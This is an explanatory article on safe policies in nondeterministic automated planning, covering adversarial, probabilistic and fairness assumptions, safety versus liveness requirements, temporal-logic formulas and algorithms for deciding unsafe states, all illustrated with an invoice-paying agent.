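# Safe agent policies under adversarial, probabilistic and fair nondeterminism

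## What a policy is and who decides the outcomes of its actions

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program uses a model of the available actions to work out what an agent should do to reach a goal. In the simplest models, every action has exactly one result, and a plan is a list of steps. Many real actions have several possible results. A payment request goes through or fails, a robot's gripper lifts a block or drops it, and a customer accepts an offer or declines. Planning researchers call this nondeterminism, meaning that the same action in the same state can lead to any of several next states listed in the model. A fixed list of steps is then of little use, because the right second step depends on how the first one turned out. The agent needs a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation it may face.

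Some authors call a policy safe if it never reaches a bad state, and others if it can always reach the goal. Whether a policy is safe depends on both the policy and an assumption about who or what picks among the possible results of an action. Researchers in planning and program verification have formalized three such assumptions: an opponent picks the result, the result is random with known probabilities, or an unknown process picks it but never withholds a possible result forever. A policy that is sound under one of these assumptions can be worthless under another.

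### Domains, policies and policy graphs

A nondeterministic domain consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function T that assigns to each state s and action a the set T(s, a) of states that may come next. The agent cannot take action a in state s if T(s, a) is empty, and the action is deterministic in that state if T(s, a) has exactly one member.

The textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) illustrates the definition with a harbour. A crew unloads a container from a ship and then parks it. The action "park" has three possible next states: the container ends up in one of two parking areas or, when neither has room, in a transit area. The uncertainty comes from other crews, who fill and empty the same areas at times the planner cannot foresee, and not from any randomness in parking itself. The textbook suggests treating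 a result as nondeterministic whenever it depends on something the agent does not know, much as people treat the output of a random number generator as random although many generators are deterministic. The set T(s, a) must therefore include not only the action's own effects but also the states that could result if something else in the world changes while the action is under way. A guarantee that a planner computes from the model does not cover next states that the modeller forgot to list, and Ghallab and colleagues warn that no model of the world is perfect.

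In its simplest form, a policy is a function π that maps a state s to an action π(s) available in s. It need not cover every state. The agent observes the current state s, performs π(s), and repeats these steps until it reaches a state the policy does not cover, where it stops.

Once the policy and starting state are fixed, the agent usually can't reach most of the domain's states. To find the states it can reach, we begin with the starting state and repeatedly add every state in T(s, π(s)) for each state s already found, until no new states appear. These states and the transitions between them form the policy graph, which the textbook calls the reachability graph. Each run of the agent follows one path through this graph, but we can't know in advance which one. Many questions about a policy can be answered by checking which states its graph contains and whether the graph has a loop.

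Some sensible instructions do not fit the plain definition of a policy as a function from states to actions. The lecture slides *Acting with Nondeterministic Models* (Nau, 2025) give the example of trying to open a door twice and, if it stays shut, going to another door. The door is closed after both failures, so the world is in the same state and only the agent's record of what it has done has changed. A function from states to actions has to prescribe the same action both times, so it can produce endless attempts or none, but never exactly two.

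There are two ways to allow such instructions. The first is to let the policy depend on the whole sequence of states so far. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2020) defines a policy this way from the outset. In practice a small part of that history is often enough, and engineers represent it with a finite-state machine. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) describes the usual kind, a Mealy machine, which has a finite set of memory states, a rule that selects the next action from the memory state and the current state of the world, and a rule that updates the memory after each move. The second way is to include the memory in the state itself, so that "door closed, no attempts yet" and "door closed, one attempt" become different states. The plain definition then works again, but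 the domain is larger.

All of this assumes full observability, which means that the agent is never uncertain about the current state, though it may not be able to predict the next one. *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis* (D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina, 2018) describes an agent that cannot control the effect of an action but can observe which effect occurred. Planning under these conditions is called fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning. The assumption may be harmless for a robot with good cameras. It is more demanding for a software agent whose request to a server times out, because the agent must find out whether the server acted on the request before it can know the current state.

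### Three readings of the same list

The set T(s, a) lists the possible outcomes of taking action a in state s, but does not specify how one of them is determined. The adversarial, probabilistic and fairness assumptions differ on this point.

If an opponent picks the outcome of each action, the agent and the opponent are playing a game on a graph. The agent chooses an action a in state s, the opponent chooses any member of T(s, a), and play continues from there. A policy passes only if it meets the requirement against every sequence of choices the opponent could make. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) uses this interpretation, with an "unsafety player" who tries to steer the agent into a state it must avoid. The opponent is a way to require that the worst case be acceptable, so the model can apply to a bank's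 server without assuming the server is hostile. It can also literally describe hostile users or attackers.

This reading comes from logic and program verification. In the 1950s the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of automatically constructing a program from a specification, or showing that no correct program exists. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) presents Church's problem as an infinite game in which, each round, the environment supplies an input letter and the program responds with an output letter. A winning strategy is a program that meets its specification whatever inputs arrive. Robert McNaughton in 1966, and Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber in 1969, connected the problem to automata theory. Their work grew into the field now called reactive synthesis.

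When chance decides the outcome with known probabilities, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which adds to the domain a probability for each member of T(s, a). These probabilities sum to one and depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. Randour fits MDPs into the same family of games by replacing the opponent with a player who moves at random. Specialists half-jokingly call this a one-and-a-half-player game, and a game with both an opponent and chance a two-and-a-half-player game. Once the policy is fixed, the agent has no choices left and the process is purely random, so an analyst can evaluate the policy by computing the probability that the agent reaches its goal, or that it ends up somewhere it should not be, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

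That number is only as reliable as the probabilities used to compute it. Ghallab and colleagues argue that a probabilistic model can mislead without solid statistics, and that designers of safety-critical systems must handle improbable outcomes as carefully as probable ones. In one of their examples, an agent must have a response to a failed bank transaction, however rarely it happens. Their argument is a reason not to rely on poor estimates. It is less persuasive where good statistics exist and every available action carries some small risk, because the designer then needs a way to compare the risks.

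The remaining assumption, fairness, specifies no probabilities but rules out an opponent that can make the agent fail forever. Aminof and colleagues use the action "remove block A from the table", which may succeed or leave the block where it was. An opponent could make every attempt fail. Under fairness, the agent may have bad luck for a long time, but not forever. State-action fairness, one of two exact versions, requires that if an action is taken infinitely often in a state, each of its outcomes occurs infinitely often there. The other, stochastic fairness, requires that each outcome has some positive probability at every attempt, though that probability may be unknown. The two versions agree on which policies eventually reach a goal state, but Aminof and colleagues show that they can disagree for more complex requirements on the order of events.

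*Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes state-action fairness from play against an opponent only by which runs must be considered. Against an opponent, every run that the policy allows counts. Under fairness, one may disregard any infinite run that keeps returning to some state while one of that state's possible successors appears only finitely often. Every finite run still counts, so fairness guarantees nothing about a single attempt, or about the first thousand.

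Planning researchers arrived at this assumption through model checking, which verifies a system by exploring all the states of a model of it. In *Automatic OBDD-based Generation of Universal Plans in Non-Deterministic Domains*, Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso (1998) built a planner that first looks for a plan certain to reach the goal whatever happens. If there is none, it looks for a plan that keeps trying in a loop, which is guaranteed to reach the goal provided that a possible way out of the loop will not be "ignored forever". Their *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking* treats the first kind of plan separately. In *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*, Daniele, Traverso and Vardi (1999) used temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always or eventually, to define the plans that keep trying.

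*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) uses together the three names that are now standard. A weak plan has a chance of reaching the goal, a strong plan is guaranteed to reach it, and a strong cyclic plan reaches it by repeated attempts. The fairness assumption stayed informal for some time. D'Ippolito and colleagues point out that the early definitions required the goal to remain reachable throughout the plan, but did not state what the environment must be like for such a plan to work. They expressed this missing condition as a logical formula.

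### An agent that pays invoices

The following small example compares these assumptions on the same policies. An agent has one invoice to deal with, and the domain has four states. The invoice starts *open*. It may become *paid*, which is the goal; *paid twice*, which is a fail state, meaning a state the agent must never reach; or *handed to a person*, which is neither a goal nor a failure. These last three states are final, so the agent acts only while the invoice is open, and it has three actions to choose from.

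| Action in "open" | Possible next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keyed payment | paid | 0.9 |
| | open | 0.1 |
| Plain payment | paid | 0.999 |
| | paid twice | 0.001 |
| Hand over | handed to a person | 1 |

A keyed payment carries a unique identifier, so the bank can recognise a repeated request and execute it at most once. It fails fairly often in this example, but a failure leaves the invoice open and does no damage. A plain payment has no identifier. It nearly always works, but the software may resend the request by itself, in which case the bank pays twice. The probabilities are made up and matter only when the domain is treated as an MDP. If we assume instead that an opponent or a fair process chooses the outcomes, the first two columns describe the whole domain.

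Policy A makes the keyed payment and repeats it until the invoice is paid. Its policy graph has two states, open and paid, and a loop from open back to itself. Policy B makes the plain payment, and its graph has three states, open, paid and paid twice, with no loop.

Policy C tries the keyed payment at most three times and then hands the invoice over. Like the instruction about the door, it needs a memory, because a policy based only on the state "open" must either pay every time or hand over at once. A counter of failed attempts provides this memory by splitting "open" into four states, for zero, one, two and three failures. Policy C makes a keyed payment in the first three and hands over in the fourth. The enlarged domain has seven states, and all except "paid twice" appear in the graph of policy C. The graph has no loop because every failed attempt raises the counter.

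The table gives policy B a success probability of 0.999. Policy C succeeds on the first attempt with probability 0.9, on the second with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and on the third with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, which also adds up to 0.999. All three attempts fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. We can multiply these probabilities because the model gives every attempt the same chance of failure, whatever happened before. A bank outage that outlasted all three attempts would break this assumption. Policy C sends an average of 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11 payment requests per invoice, only 0.11 more than a single attempt would require.

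Policies B and C therefore succeed equally often, and they would score the same on a test that records only whether the agent paid the invoice correctly. Each fails with probability 0.001, but they fail differently. Over a million invoices, policy B would pay about a thousand twice, while policy C would leave about a thousand for a person to handle.

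## Separate what must never happen from what must get done

Policies B and C succeed equally often. Researchers use the word "safe" in two senses, and policy C is safe in only one of them, though it is the only policy most people would call safe.

### Two definitions of a safe policy

Nau's slides for his textbook with Ghallab and Traverso define a solution as a policy with at least one run that ends in a goal state. A solution is safe if a goal can still be reached from every state the policy can lead to. A safe policy is "acyclic safe" if its graph has no loop, in which case an agent that follows it is certain to stop at a goal, and "cyclic safe" if its graph has a loop. These two kinds of policy are also called strong and strong-cyclic. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise describe strong policies as strong-cyclic policies that never visit a state twice.

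One of Nau's harbour policies unloads the container, parks it, and delivers it if it is in the first parking area. But the container may end up in the second parking area or the transit area, where the policy has no action, so the agent stops. The policy is unsafe by this definition, even though the container is undamaged and no one has been harmed.

Schmalz and Jain use the other sense, which is also the one in model checking. They call a policy safe if none of its runs contains a fail state. Their example is a self-driving car that must never crash into a wall. The definition does not mention a goal, so a policy that leaves the car parked satisfies it.

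The invoice agent's equivalent of the parked car is an idle policy that takes no action, so its graph is the single state "open". This policy is safe in Schmalz and Jain's sense because it never pays twice, but unsafe in the textbook's sense because it never pays at all. Policy C is also safe in the first sense. It is unsafe in the second because it may end with the invoice handed to a person, and the agent can't reach "paid" from there. Policy A is safe in both senses and policy B in neither.

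A policy can also be safe only in the textbook's sense. Suppose we added an action that reclaims a duplicate payment and leads from "paid twice" to "paid". With this action, Policy B could always still reach the goal, but it would make duplicate payments as often as before. Since neither definition implies the other, a specification is clearer if it replaces the word "safe" with two requirements: an avoidance requirement that the agent never reach a fail state, and a goal requirement that it eventually reach a goal.

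### Safety and liveness properties

*Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) makes the difference precise. It defines requirements as conditions on infinite runs, and we can include an agent that stops by letting it remain in its last state forever. A requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it starts with a bad prefix, a finite sequence of steps after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement. For "never pay twice", the step from "open" to "paid twice" is a bad prefix, because no later event can undo the fact that the bank paid twice.

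A liveness property is a requirement that can still be met after any finite sequence of steps. For example, an agent that must eventually pay an invoice may still succeed after a thousand failed attempts. Someone watching the agent can notice when it violates a safety property, but can never establish from observation alone that it has violated a liveness property.

The simplest safety properties are invariants, conditions that every reachable state must satisfy. To check one, a program visits each state in the policy graph once, in time proportional to the number of states and transitions. If it finds a bad state, it can also report the path that led there. Other safety properties depend on the order of events. Baier and Katoen's example is a cash machine that may pay out only after the customer has entered the correct PIN. The state "paying out" alone does not show whether this happened.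 If the state also records that the customer entered the correct PIN, the requirement becomes an invariant, just as a counter made policy C a plain function of the state. Recording such history lets fail states express much more than visibly bad situations, but it makes the domain larger.

Baier and Katoen point out that an algorithm can satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. If two programs must never use a shared resource at the same time, an algorithm that never lets either one use it meets the requirement. Designers therefore add a liveness property, for example that every waiting program eventually gets its turn. Every requirement on runs is equivalent to a safety property combined with a liveness property, so "pay the invoice exactly once" splits into "never pay twice" and "eventually pay".

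### The requirements as formulas

Temporal logic expresses these requirements as short, exact formulas that a program can check. In computation tree logic (CTL), G means "always" and F means "at some point", and both describe a single run. Putting A in front means "on every run from here", and putting E in front means "on some run from here". The probabilistic version, PCTL, replaces A and E with a bound on the probability that a run from here satisfies the rest of the formula.

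| Formula | In words | Policies that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| AG not fail | On every run, the agent never reaches a fail state. | A, C, idle |
| EF goal | On some run, the agent reaches a goal (weak). | A, B, C |
| AF goal | On every run, the agent reaches a goal (strong). | none |
| AG EF goal | Whatever has happened so far, some continuation reaches a goal (strong-cyclic). | A |
| P≤0.001 [F fail] | The probability of ever reaching a fail state is at most 0.001. | A, B, C, idle |
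| P≥0.999 [F goal] | The probability of reaching a goal is at least 0.999. | A, B, C |

In a finite policy graph, AF goal implies a bound on the number of steps, even though the formula doesn't mention one. A run that revisited a state before reaching the goal could repeat that loop forever, so every run must reach the goal in fewer steps than the graph has states. No policy for the invoice satisfies AF goal, because an opponent can make every keyed payment fail and any plain payment go through twice.

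In AG EF goal, AG covers every state the agent might reach, and EF requires only that some path from each of those states leads to the goal.

### Why fairness makes no difference to avoidance

Whether a policy achieves its goal can depend heavily on who picks the outcomes. Policy A pays the invoice with probability one, as strong-cyclic policies do in general according to Aminof and colleagues, but an opponent could keep it trying forever. For avoidance requirements, every policy that is acceptable under fairness is also acceptable against an opponent.

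To see why, take any policy and give each outcome listed in its graph some positive probability. The claim is that the following are either all true or all false:

1. An opponent who picks the outcomes cannot bring the agent to a fail state.
2. No fair run contains a fail state.
3. The probability of ever reaching a fail state is zero.

If the policy graph contains no fail state, all three statements are true. If it does contain one, some path leads there from the starting state in a finite number of steps, n, because the graph consists of states the agent can reach. An opponent can pick the outcomes along this path, so the first statement is false. The probability of following the path is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each factor is the probability of one outcome. A product of finitely many positive numbers is positive, so the third statement is also false.

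To show that the second statement is false, we construct a fair run that contains the fail state. We follow the n-step path to the fail state and then let the outcomes take turns. Each time the agent repeats an action in a state, the next outcome on the list occurs. If the agent takes that action there infinitely often, each outcome occurs infinitely often, so the continuation is fair. The complete run is also fair, because fairness depends only on what happens infinitely often and the first n steps don't affect that.

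Baier and Katoen prove a more general theorem that covers any safety property. They call a fairness assumption realizable if every reachable state has at least one fair run starting from it. A system satisfies a safety property under a realizable fairness assumption exactly when it satisfies the property with no fairness assumption. The argument is the same, with a bad prefix in place of the path to a fail state. The turn-taking construction above shows that state-action fairness is always realizable.

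The condition matters because an unrealizable assumption can hide a real violation. Baier and Katoen give an example with two states. A system can repeat an action α in the first state forever, or move to the second state, where α is no longer possible. If we assume that α occurs infinitely often, the only run left is the one that never leaves the first state. The system then satisfies "never enter the second state", even though nothing prevents it from going there. An engineer could make this mistake by assuming that a server always comes back online, even though one of the failures under study destroys it. The check would then exclude every run in which the server is destroyed.

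A violation counts even if it is very unlikely. Suppose the supplier charges a penalty after five failed payment attempts, and the designer makes "overdue" a fail state. Policy A can reach it only through five failures in a row, each with probability 0.1, so the probability of reaching it is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. A test of a thousand invoices would have only about a 1% chance of including such a run, but a million invoices would produce about ten penalties on average. On most of these runs the sixth attempt succeeds, so the run is fair and ends with a paid invoice, but the supplier has still charged the penalty.

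*The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2011) reaches the same conclusion without probabilities or fairness. A hostile player and a friendly player take turns controlling the outcomes, each for a finite number of steps at a time, and the order of turns determines how demanding a requirement is. A policy is strong if it reaches the goal with the hostile player in control throughout, weak if it does so with the friendly player in control throughout, and strong-cyclic if it does so when the hostile player starts and then hands over for good. For goals of the form "reach q", other orders of play produce no new requirements. For avoidance requirements, of the form "always q", the strong-cyclic version is identical to the strong version, because the hostile player can break the condition before the friendly player takes over.

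Pistore and Vardi find one intermediate level for "always q", in which the friendly player moves first and the hostile player controls everything afterwards. This level works poorly as a prohibition because Policy B passes. The friendly player can choose the outcome "paid", after which nothing can go wrong.

Schmalz and Jain rely on the same fact when they describe fail-state avoidance as a game while keeping the fairness assumption of FOND planning. They note that an opponent trying to reach a fail state in finitely many steps has no reason to trap the agent in a loop.

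### Where the result stops applying

The result holds only for the outcomes listed in the model. The table for the invoice agent has no outcome in which a keyed payment pays twice. If the bank keeps identifiers for only a day, a retry the next day may pay twice. Policy A would still satisfy AG not fail in the model, whoever picks the outcomes, so we would wrongly conclude that it is safe.

A list of outcomes can also be too long. If it includes an outcome that never occurs, or one that cannot occur after a particular history, an opponent in the model can still choose it. For example, a bank that restarts its server after four failures might never fail five times in a row. Policy A would then never incur the penalty in practice, but it would still fail in the model until the designer added the restart. This error is less dangerous than leaving out a possible outcome, but it may lead a designer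 to discard a good policy.

The proof also requires each outcome to have positive probability. This can fail when an outcome is a real number, such as the distance a vehicle takes to stop. Under a normal distribution, every exact distance has probability zero. If the only fail state were a stop at exactly 20 metres, the vehicle would avoid it with probability one, but an opponent could choose it. In practice, a fail state is more likely to cover a range, such as every distance beyond 20 metres. A normal distribution gives every such range some probability, however far it lies from the average, so the vehicle can't be guaranteed to stop within 20 metres. The designer has to assume a maximum error or accept a small probability of failure.

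### Only a numerical limit relaxes a prohibition

The choice between a strong and a strong-cyclic guarantee therefore determines whether the agent may rely on repeated attempts to get its work done. It doesn't change what the agent must never do. Adding "assuming the environment is fair" to a prohibition permits no additional policies, at least if the assumption is realizable.

This makes a strict prohibition easier to check than a goal. Katoen (2019) explains in *Model Checking Lecture #14* that too strong a fairness assumption can make a requirement appear to hold by excluding realistic runs, while too weak an assumption can make it appear to fail because of runs that would never happen. In one of his examples, a thread keeps increasing a number until another thread sets it to −1, so the program terminates only if the second thread gets to run. For an avoidance requirement, the analyst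 can check the whole graph without choosing a fairness assumption.

The drawback of a strict prohibition is that it treats all possible violations alike. Policy B, which pays twice once in a thousand invoices, violates AG not fail just as a policy that always paid twice would. If the company will accept one duplicate in a thousand, it has to write that number into the requirement, as in P≤0.001 [F fail]. It then needs trustworthy probabilities, whereas a company that tolerates no duplicates needs only the list of possible outcomes.

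### Deadlines turn goals into prohibitions

The penalty after five failed attempts turned the liveness property "eventually pay" into the safety property "pay within five attempts", since five attempts without payment form a bad prefix. We can turn any goal requirement with a deadline into a safety property by adding a step counter to the state. We then mark as a fail state every state in which the counter has reached its limit and the agent has not reached the goal.

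Once the requirement has this form, fairness no longer helps. Policy A satisfies AG EF goal, but it violates every deadline of the form "pay within k attempts", because k failures in a row are always possible. A later deadline only makes a violation less likely. In the example, the probability of a violation is 0.1ᵏ, so the deadline must allow at least six attempts to keep that probability at or below one in a million.

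A designer who wants certainty can instead change what the agent has to achieve by the deadline. If either paying the invoice or handing it to a person is acceptable, policy C always meets a deadline of four actions, because it tries to pay up to three times and hands the invoice over if all three attempts fail. That guarantee may be all the company needs.

The designer can also make a stronger assumption about the environment. *Finitary Fairness* studies systems in which each run has some unknown bound k on how many times in a row the system can postpone an available transition. For the bank, this would mean that a keyed payment never fails more than k times in a row, so Policy A would always pay within k + 1 attempts. However, the designer would have to know k to promise payment by a particular date.

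### Turning a prohibition into a goal

The opposite conversion needs no deadline. Schmalz and Jain turn any avoidance requirement into a goal requirement by adding an artificial goal state, g. In every state that is not a fail state, g becomes a possible outcome of each action. Every action in a fail state leads back to that state, so the agent can never leave. The original domain has a policy that avoids all fail states exactly when the new domain has a strong-cyclic policy for reaching g.

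If a policy avoids the fail states, each of its actions may lead to g, and under fairness the agent eventually reaches it. If a policy can enter a fail state, the agent may get trapped in a state from which it cannot reach g, so the policy is not strong-cyclic. In the invoice example, policy A passes because g is a possible next state after every keyed payment and after every step of waiting once the invoice is paid. Policy B fails because it can get trapped in "paid twice". The idle policy passes if we represent idleness as an action that leaves the invoice open. This is the correct result because the conversion preserves only the avoidance requirement.

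Fairness is only a device here, since the artificial goal does not exist in the real world and the resulting policy avoids the fail states even against an opponent. The practical benefit is that planners written to find strong-cyclic policies, such as PR2, can also solve avoidance problems. Schmalz and Jain still developed algorithms that search for avoiding policies directly, because they wanted a fair comparison with an earlier method and a sharper analysis of running times, and because their test problems were written in JANI, a modelling language that researchers are still learning to translate into the languages such planners accept.

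## Guarantee the result against every possible outcome

A program can work backwards from the goal to find a strong policy, which reaches the goal whatever the outcomes, or to show that none exists. A similar calculation works backwards from the fail states to find the unsafe states, from which no policy can guarantee avoiding failure.

### Working backwards from the goal

The calculation builds a set W of states from which the agent can force its way to the goal. W starts as the set of goal states. In each round, the program looks for states with an available action whose outcomes all lie in W already:

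Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ {s : T(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ for some action a available in s}

The program adds these states to W and records the action that qualified each one, and these actions make up the policy. From a state added in round i, every outcome leads to a state added earlier, so the agent needs at most i steps to reach the goal. The domain is finite, so eventually a round adds nothing and the program stops. If the starting state is still outside W, no strong policy exists, because every action there has some outcome outside W and the opponent can pick it. The same is true in the next state, so the opponent can keep the agent outside W forever.

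In *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains*, Jensen and Veloso (2000) call the operation in each round a strong preimage. They point out that searching in rounds yields the policy with the fewest steps in the worst case.

For the invoice agent, W starts as {paid}. From "open", the keyed payment may leave the invoice open, the plain payment may lead to "paid twice", and handing over leads to a final state that is not a goal. The first round therefore adds no state to W, so no policy is strong, including policy A.

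If "handed to a person" also counts as a goal, the first round adds "open" and records the action of handing over. This gives a strong policy that never tries to pay, because handing over takes one step, while policy C can take four. To check policy C, we use the enlarged domain with the counter and keep only the actions that C prescribes. Round one adds the state with three failures, where C hands over. Round two adds the state with two failures, because its keyed payment leads either to "paid" or to the three-failure state. Two more rounds add the other two states, so C is strong and takes at most four actions. A designer who wants the program to find C on its own can make handing over available only after three failures.

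A planner can also search forwards. *Planning with Nondeterministic Models* (Nau, 2025) describes a procedure that keeps a list of reachable states for which it has not yet chosen an action. The procedure takes a state from the list, chooses an action and adds any new outcomes to the list. If an outcome creates a loop back to an earlier state, that choice fails. In the harbour example, a crew with a container in the second parking area can deliver it or go back. Going back would create a loop, so the search has to choose delivery. Forward search never examines states that the agent cannot reach, but it may have to undo many bad choices.

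### Working backwards from failure

For an avoidance requirement, the program builds a set U of unsafe states, which starts as the set of fail states. In each round, it adds every state in which each available action has at least one outcome in U. Final states need a "wait" action that leads back to the same state. Without it, a final state such as "paid" would have no actions, so it would meet the condition trivially and the program would mark it as unsafe.

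In the invoice example, U starts as {paid twice}. The plain payment can lead there from "open", but the keyed payment and handing over cannot, so "open" is not unsafe and the program stops. It outputs a list of permitted actions, which in "open" includes everything except the plain payment. Policies A and C and the idle policy keep to this list. Policy B's plain payment is a fault, meaning a choice that can take the agent from a state that is not unsafe to one that is.

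An agent can commit a fault well before any damage is visible. Suppose it can also put the invoice into an overnight batch, which the bank will execute as a plain payment and nobody can recall. The only action in the state "in batch" is to wait, and waiting may lead to "paid twice", so the first round adds "in batch" to U even though no money has moved. The agent commits the fault when it submits the batch.

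When a requirement has both parts, the program should first compute U, delete every action that can lead into U, and only then search for a strong policy. The added action that reclaims a duplicate payment leads from "paid twice" to "paid". Without the deletions, a search backwards from "paid" would therefore add "paid twice" in the first round and "open" in the second, with the plain payment as the action for "open". The program would then return a strong policy that sometimes pays twice.

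### Why one set grows and the other shrinks

Both calculations use the same update. Give each state a value V(s), where 0 means that the agent can meet the requirement from there and 1 means that the opponent can prevent it. The program repeatedly sets

V(s) ← minₐ max V(s′), with s′ ranging over T(s, a)

The agent picks the action with the lowest value, and the opponent then picks the outcome with the highest, as in Schmalz and Jain's avoidance calculation. For avoidance, fail states keep the value 1 and all others start at 0. Updates can only raise values, so the set of states presumed safe shrinks. For a goal requirement, goal states keep the value 0 and all others start at 1. Updates can only lower values, so the set of states from which the agent can force success grows.

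The starting values matter because of loops. If "open" started at 0 in the goal calculation, the keyed payment would lead only to states with value 0, so the update would leave "open" at 0 and policy A would wrongly count as strong. The reasoning would be circular, since it would assume that the agent is sure to succeed from "open" in order to prove it. The same circularity is harmless for avoidance. An agent that waits in "paid" forever is safe now because it will be safe after the next step. If "paid" started at 1, its only action would lead back to a state with value 1, and the program would wrongly keep it at 1. Mathematicians call the growing set a least fixed point and the shrinking one a greatest fixed point.

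### Deciding whether one state is unsafe

Often the question is about a single state, such as one that a learned policy passed through before it failed. Schmalz and Jain compare three algorithms for this case. In the table, n is the number of states, m is the total number of actions across all states, and b is the largest number of outcomes of any action.

| Algorithm | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
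|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | size of the smallest safe policy graph | exponential |
| Unsafety propagation | number of fail states | b × m |
| iPI | size of the smallest safe policy graph | b × m × n |

Unsafety propagation is an efficient version of the backward calculation. It takes an unsafe state from a queue and crosses out every action that can lead there. When a state has no actions left, it is unsafe too and is added to the queue. The program handles each transition at most once, so its running time is proportional to the number of transitions. Its weakness is that it must begin by listing the fail states, and there may be far too many to list.

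TarjanSafe, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches forwards from the state it is checking. It tries an action and checks each outcome in the same way. If any outcome is unsafe, it tries the next action, and if every action fails, it marks the state as unsafe. To handle loops, it uses Robert Tarjan's 1972 method for finding groups of states that can all reach one another. If the actions it tries first are good, it visits only the states of a small safe policy, each of them once.

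TarjanSafe can take exponential time because it confirms a state as safe only when it has finished with the whole group, and until then it may examine the same state repeatedly. Schmalz and Jain construct a domain with d layers of two states each. Every state leads to both states of the next layer, and the last layer leads to a final state that returns to the start. With 20 layers the domain has only 42 states, but TarjanSafe follows all 2²⁰ paths through it, more than a million. Schmalz and Jain state the worst case as at least 2ᵐ for m actions. Their example has 2d + 2 actions and 2ᵈ paths, which supports a lower but still exponential figure, nearer 2^(m/2).

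The iPI (improved policy iteration) algorithm starts from an initial policy and follows its graph. When it finds an unsafe state, it permanently marks that state unsafe and changes only the choices that led there. A state that looked acceptable early in a pass may lead to one marked unsafe later, so one pass may not be enough. The algorithm repeats the pass until it finds no unsafe state in the policy graph or proves that the starting state is unsafe. Each unsuccessful pass marks at least one more state unsafe, so there can be at most n such passes, where n is the number of states.

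Schmalz and Jain trained small neural network policies in several domains, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and balancing a pendulum, then tested the algorithms on states those policies could reach. The largest problems had 80 integer variables with an upper bound of 70. Unsafety propagation ran out of memory both when it stored the fail states as a list and when it stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compact graph representation that grew too large after a few rounds. The iPI variants decided almost every case within a second, and TarjanSafe did about equally well. The two differed in a new domain based on the game *Flappy Bird*, where a bird flies repeatedly through the same obstacle course and many paths pass through the same states. iPI's advantage there grew exponentially with problem size when a state was safe, but there was little difference when the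 state was unsafe, because TarjanSafe found a proof before it had to try every path.

### Linear time in a very long list

The algorithm with the best worst-case running time in the table was the only one that failed in practice. The table's running times apply when every state and transition has already been listed. Designers instead describe a domain by its variables, and k yes-or-no variables describe 2ᵏ states, so time proportional to the list is exponential in the length of the description. For example, an agent that handles 30 invoices from one account, each in one of four states, has 4³⁰ (about 10¹⁸) combinations to consider, although the description fits on a page.

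No algorithm can avoid this in every case. Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026) note in *FONDANT* that finding strong policies from such compact descriptions is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. A planner can still exploit the regularities of particular domains, but the *Flappy Bird* results show how much the choice of algorithm matters even then.

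### When a worst-case guarantee is worth having

Assuming an opponent is most clearly justified when a real one exists. Policy B's figure of one duplicate in a thousand assumes the bank is operating normally. It no longer applies if an attacker can delay the bank's replies, because the attacker may be able to trigger a resend every time. Against policy C, the most an attacker can do in the model is make all three attempts fail, so the invoice goes to a person. Processing these invoices could be a nuisance, but the company doesn't lose the money.

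The guarantee is also useful without an attacker if the probabilities are unknown or may change after deployment. If a bank becomes less reliable, the result still holds unless the bank starts to fail in a way that is not on the list of possible outcomes. The guarantee also matters when harm is irreversible, because a low average rate does not help whoever is harmed. A company may reasonably accept some duplicate payments in exchange for speed if it can recover them all, but it has less reason to do so if the money goes to an account that the supplier has closed.

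### When no policy passes

The main objection is that a careful modeller can always think of another way for an action to fail. The bank might collapse during a payment, or the recipient of an invoice might lose it. Once every action has such an outcome, W contains only the goal states and the planner reports that no strong policy exists. The designer then can't use the result to choose a careful policy over a reckless one.

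Jensen and Veloso illustrate this with a robot that has to lift a block while a baby may hit the robot and permanently break it. The robot can't stop the baby, so no policy is strong, yet lifting the block is obviously better than standing still. They also object to the "inherent pessimism" of strong planning, which selects a long route that is certain to reach the goal over one that could reach it in a single step but might loop.

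The benchmarks for strong planners provide a less artificial example. Before testing, Aminof and colleagues removed the outcome "nothing happens" from an air-travel domain and the outcome "changing the tyre fails" from a driving domain. With these outcomes included, none of the 15 air-travel problems and only 3 of the 15 driving problems had a strong policy. Without them, all 15 air-travel problems and 12 of the driving problems did. Both outcomes are realistic. Removing them is reasonable in a speed test, but a designer who removed them to obtain a guarantee would be excluding the failures that the guarantee is supposed to cover.

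Jensen and Veloso's answer was optimistic planning, which replaces "every outcome" with "some outcome" in the backward search. It always finds a policy if the goal is reachable, but it may return a risky policy even when a strong one exists. If "handed to a person" counts as a goal, the first round of the search accepts all three of the invoice agent's actions, including the plain payment.

### Best-effort policies

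Best-effort policies avoid that defect. An environment here is a rule that fixes the outcome of every action after every possible history. One policy dominates another if it reaches the goal in every environment where the other does, and strictly dominates it if it also succeeds in at least one environment where the other fails. A policy is best-effort if no policy strictly dominates it, so any change that makes it succeed in a new environment must also make it fail in one where it used to succeed.

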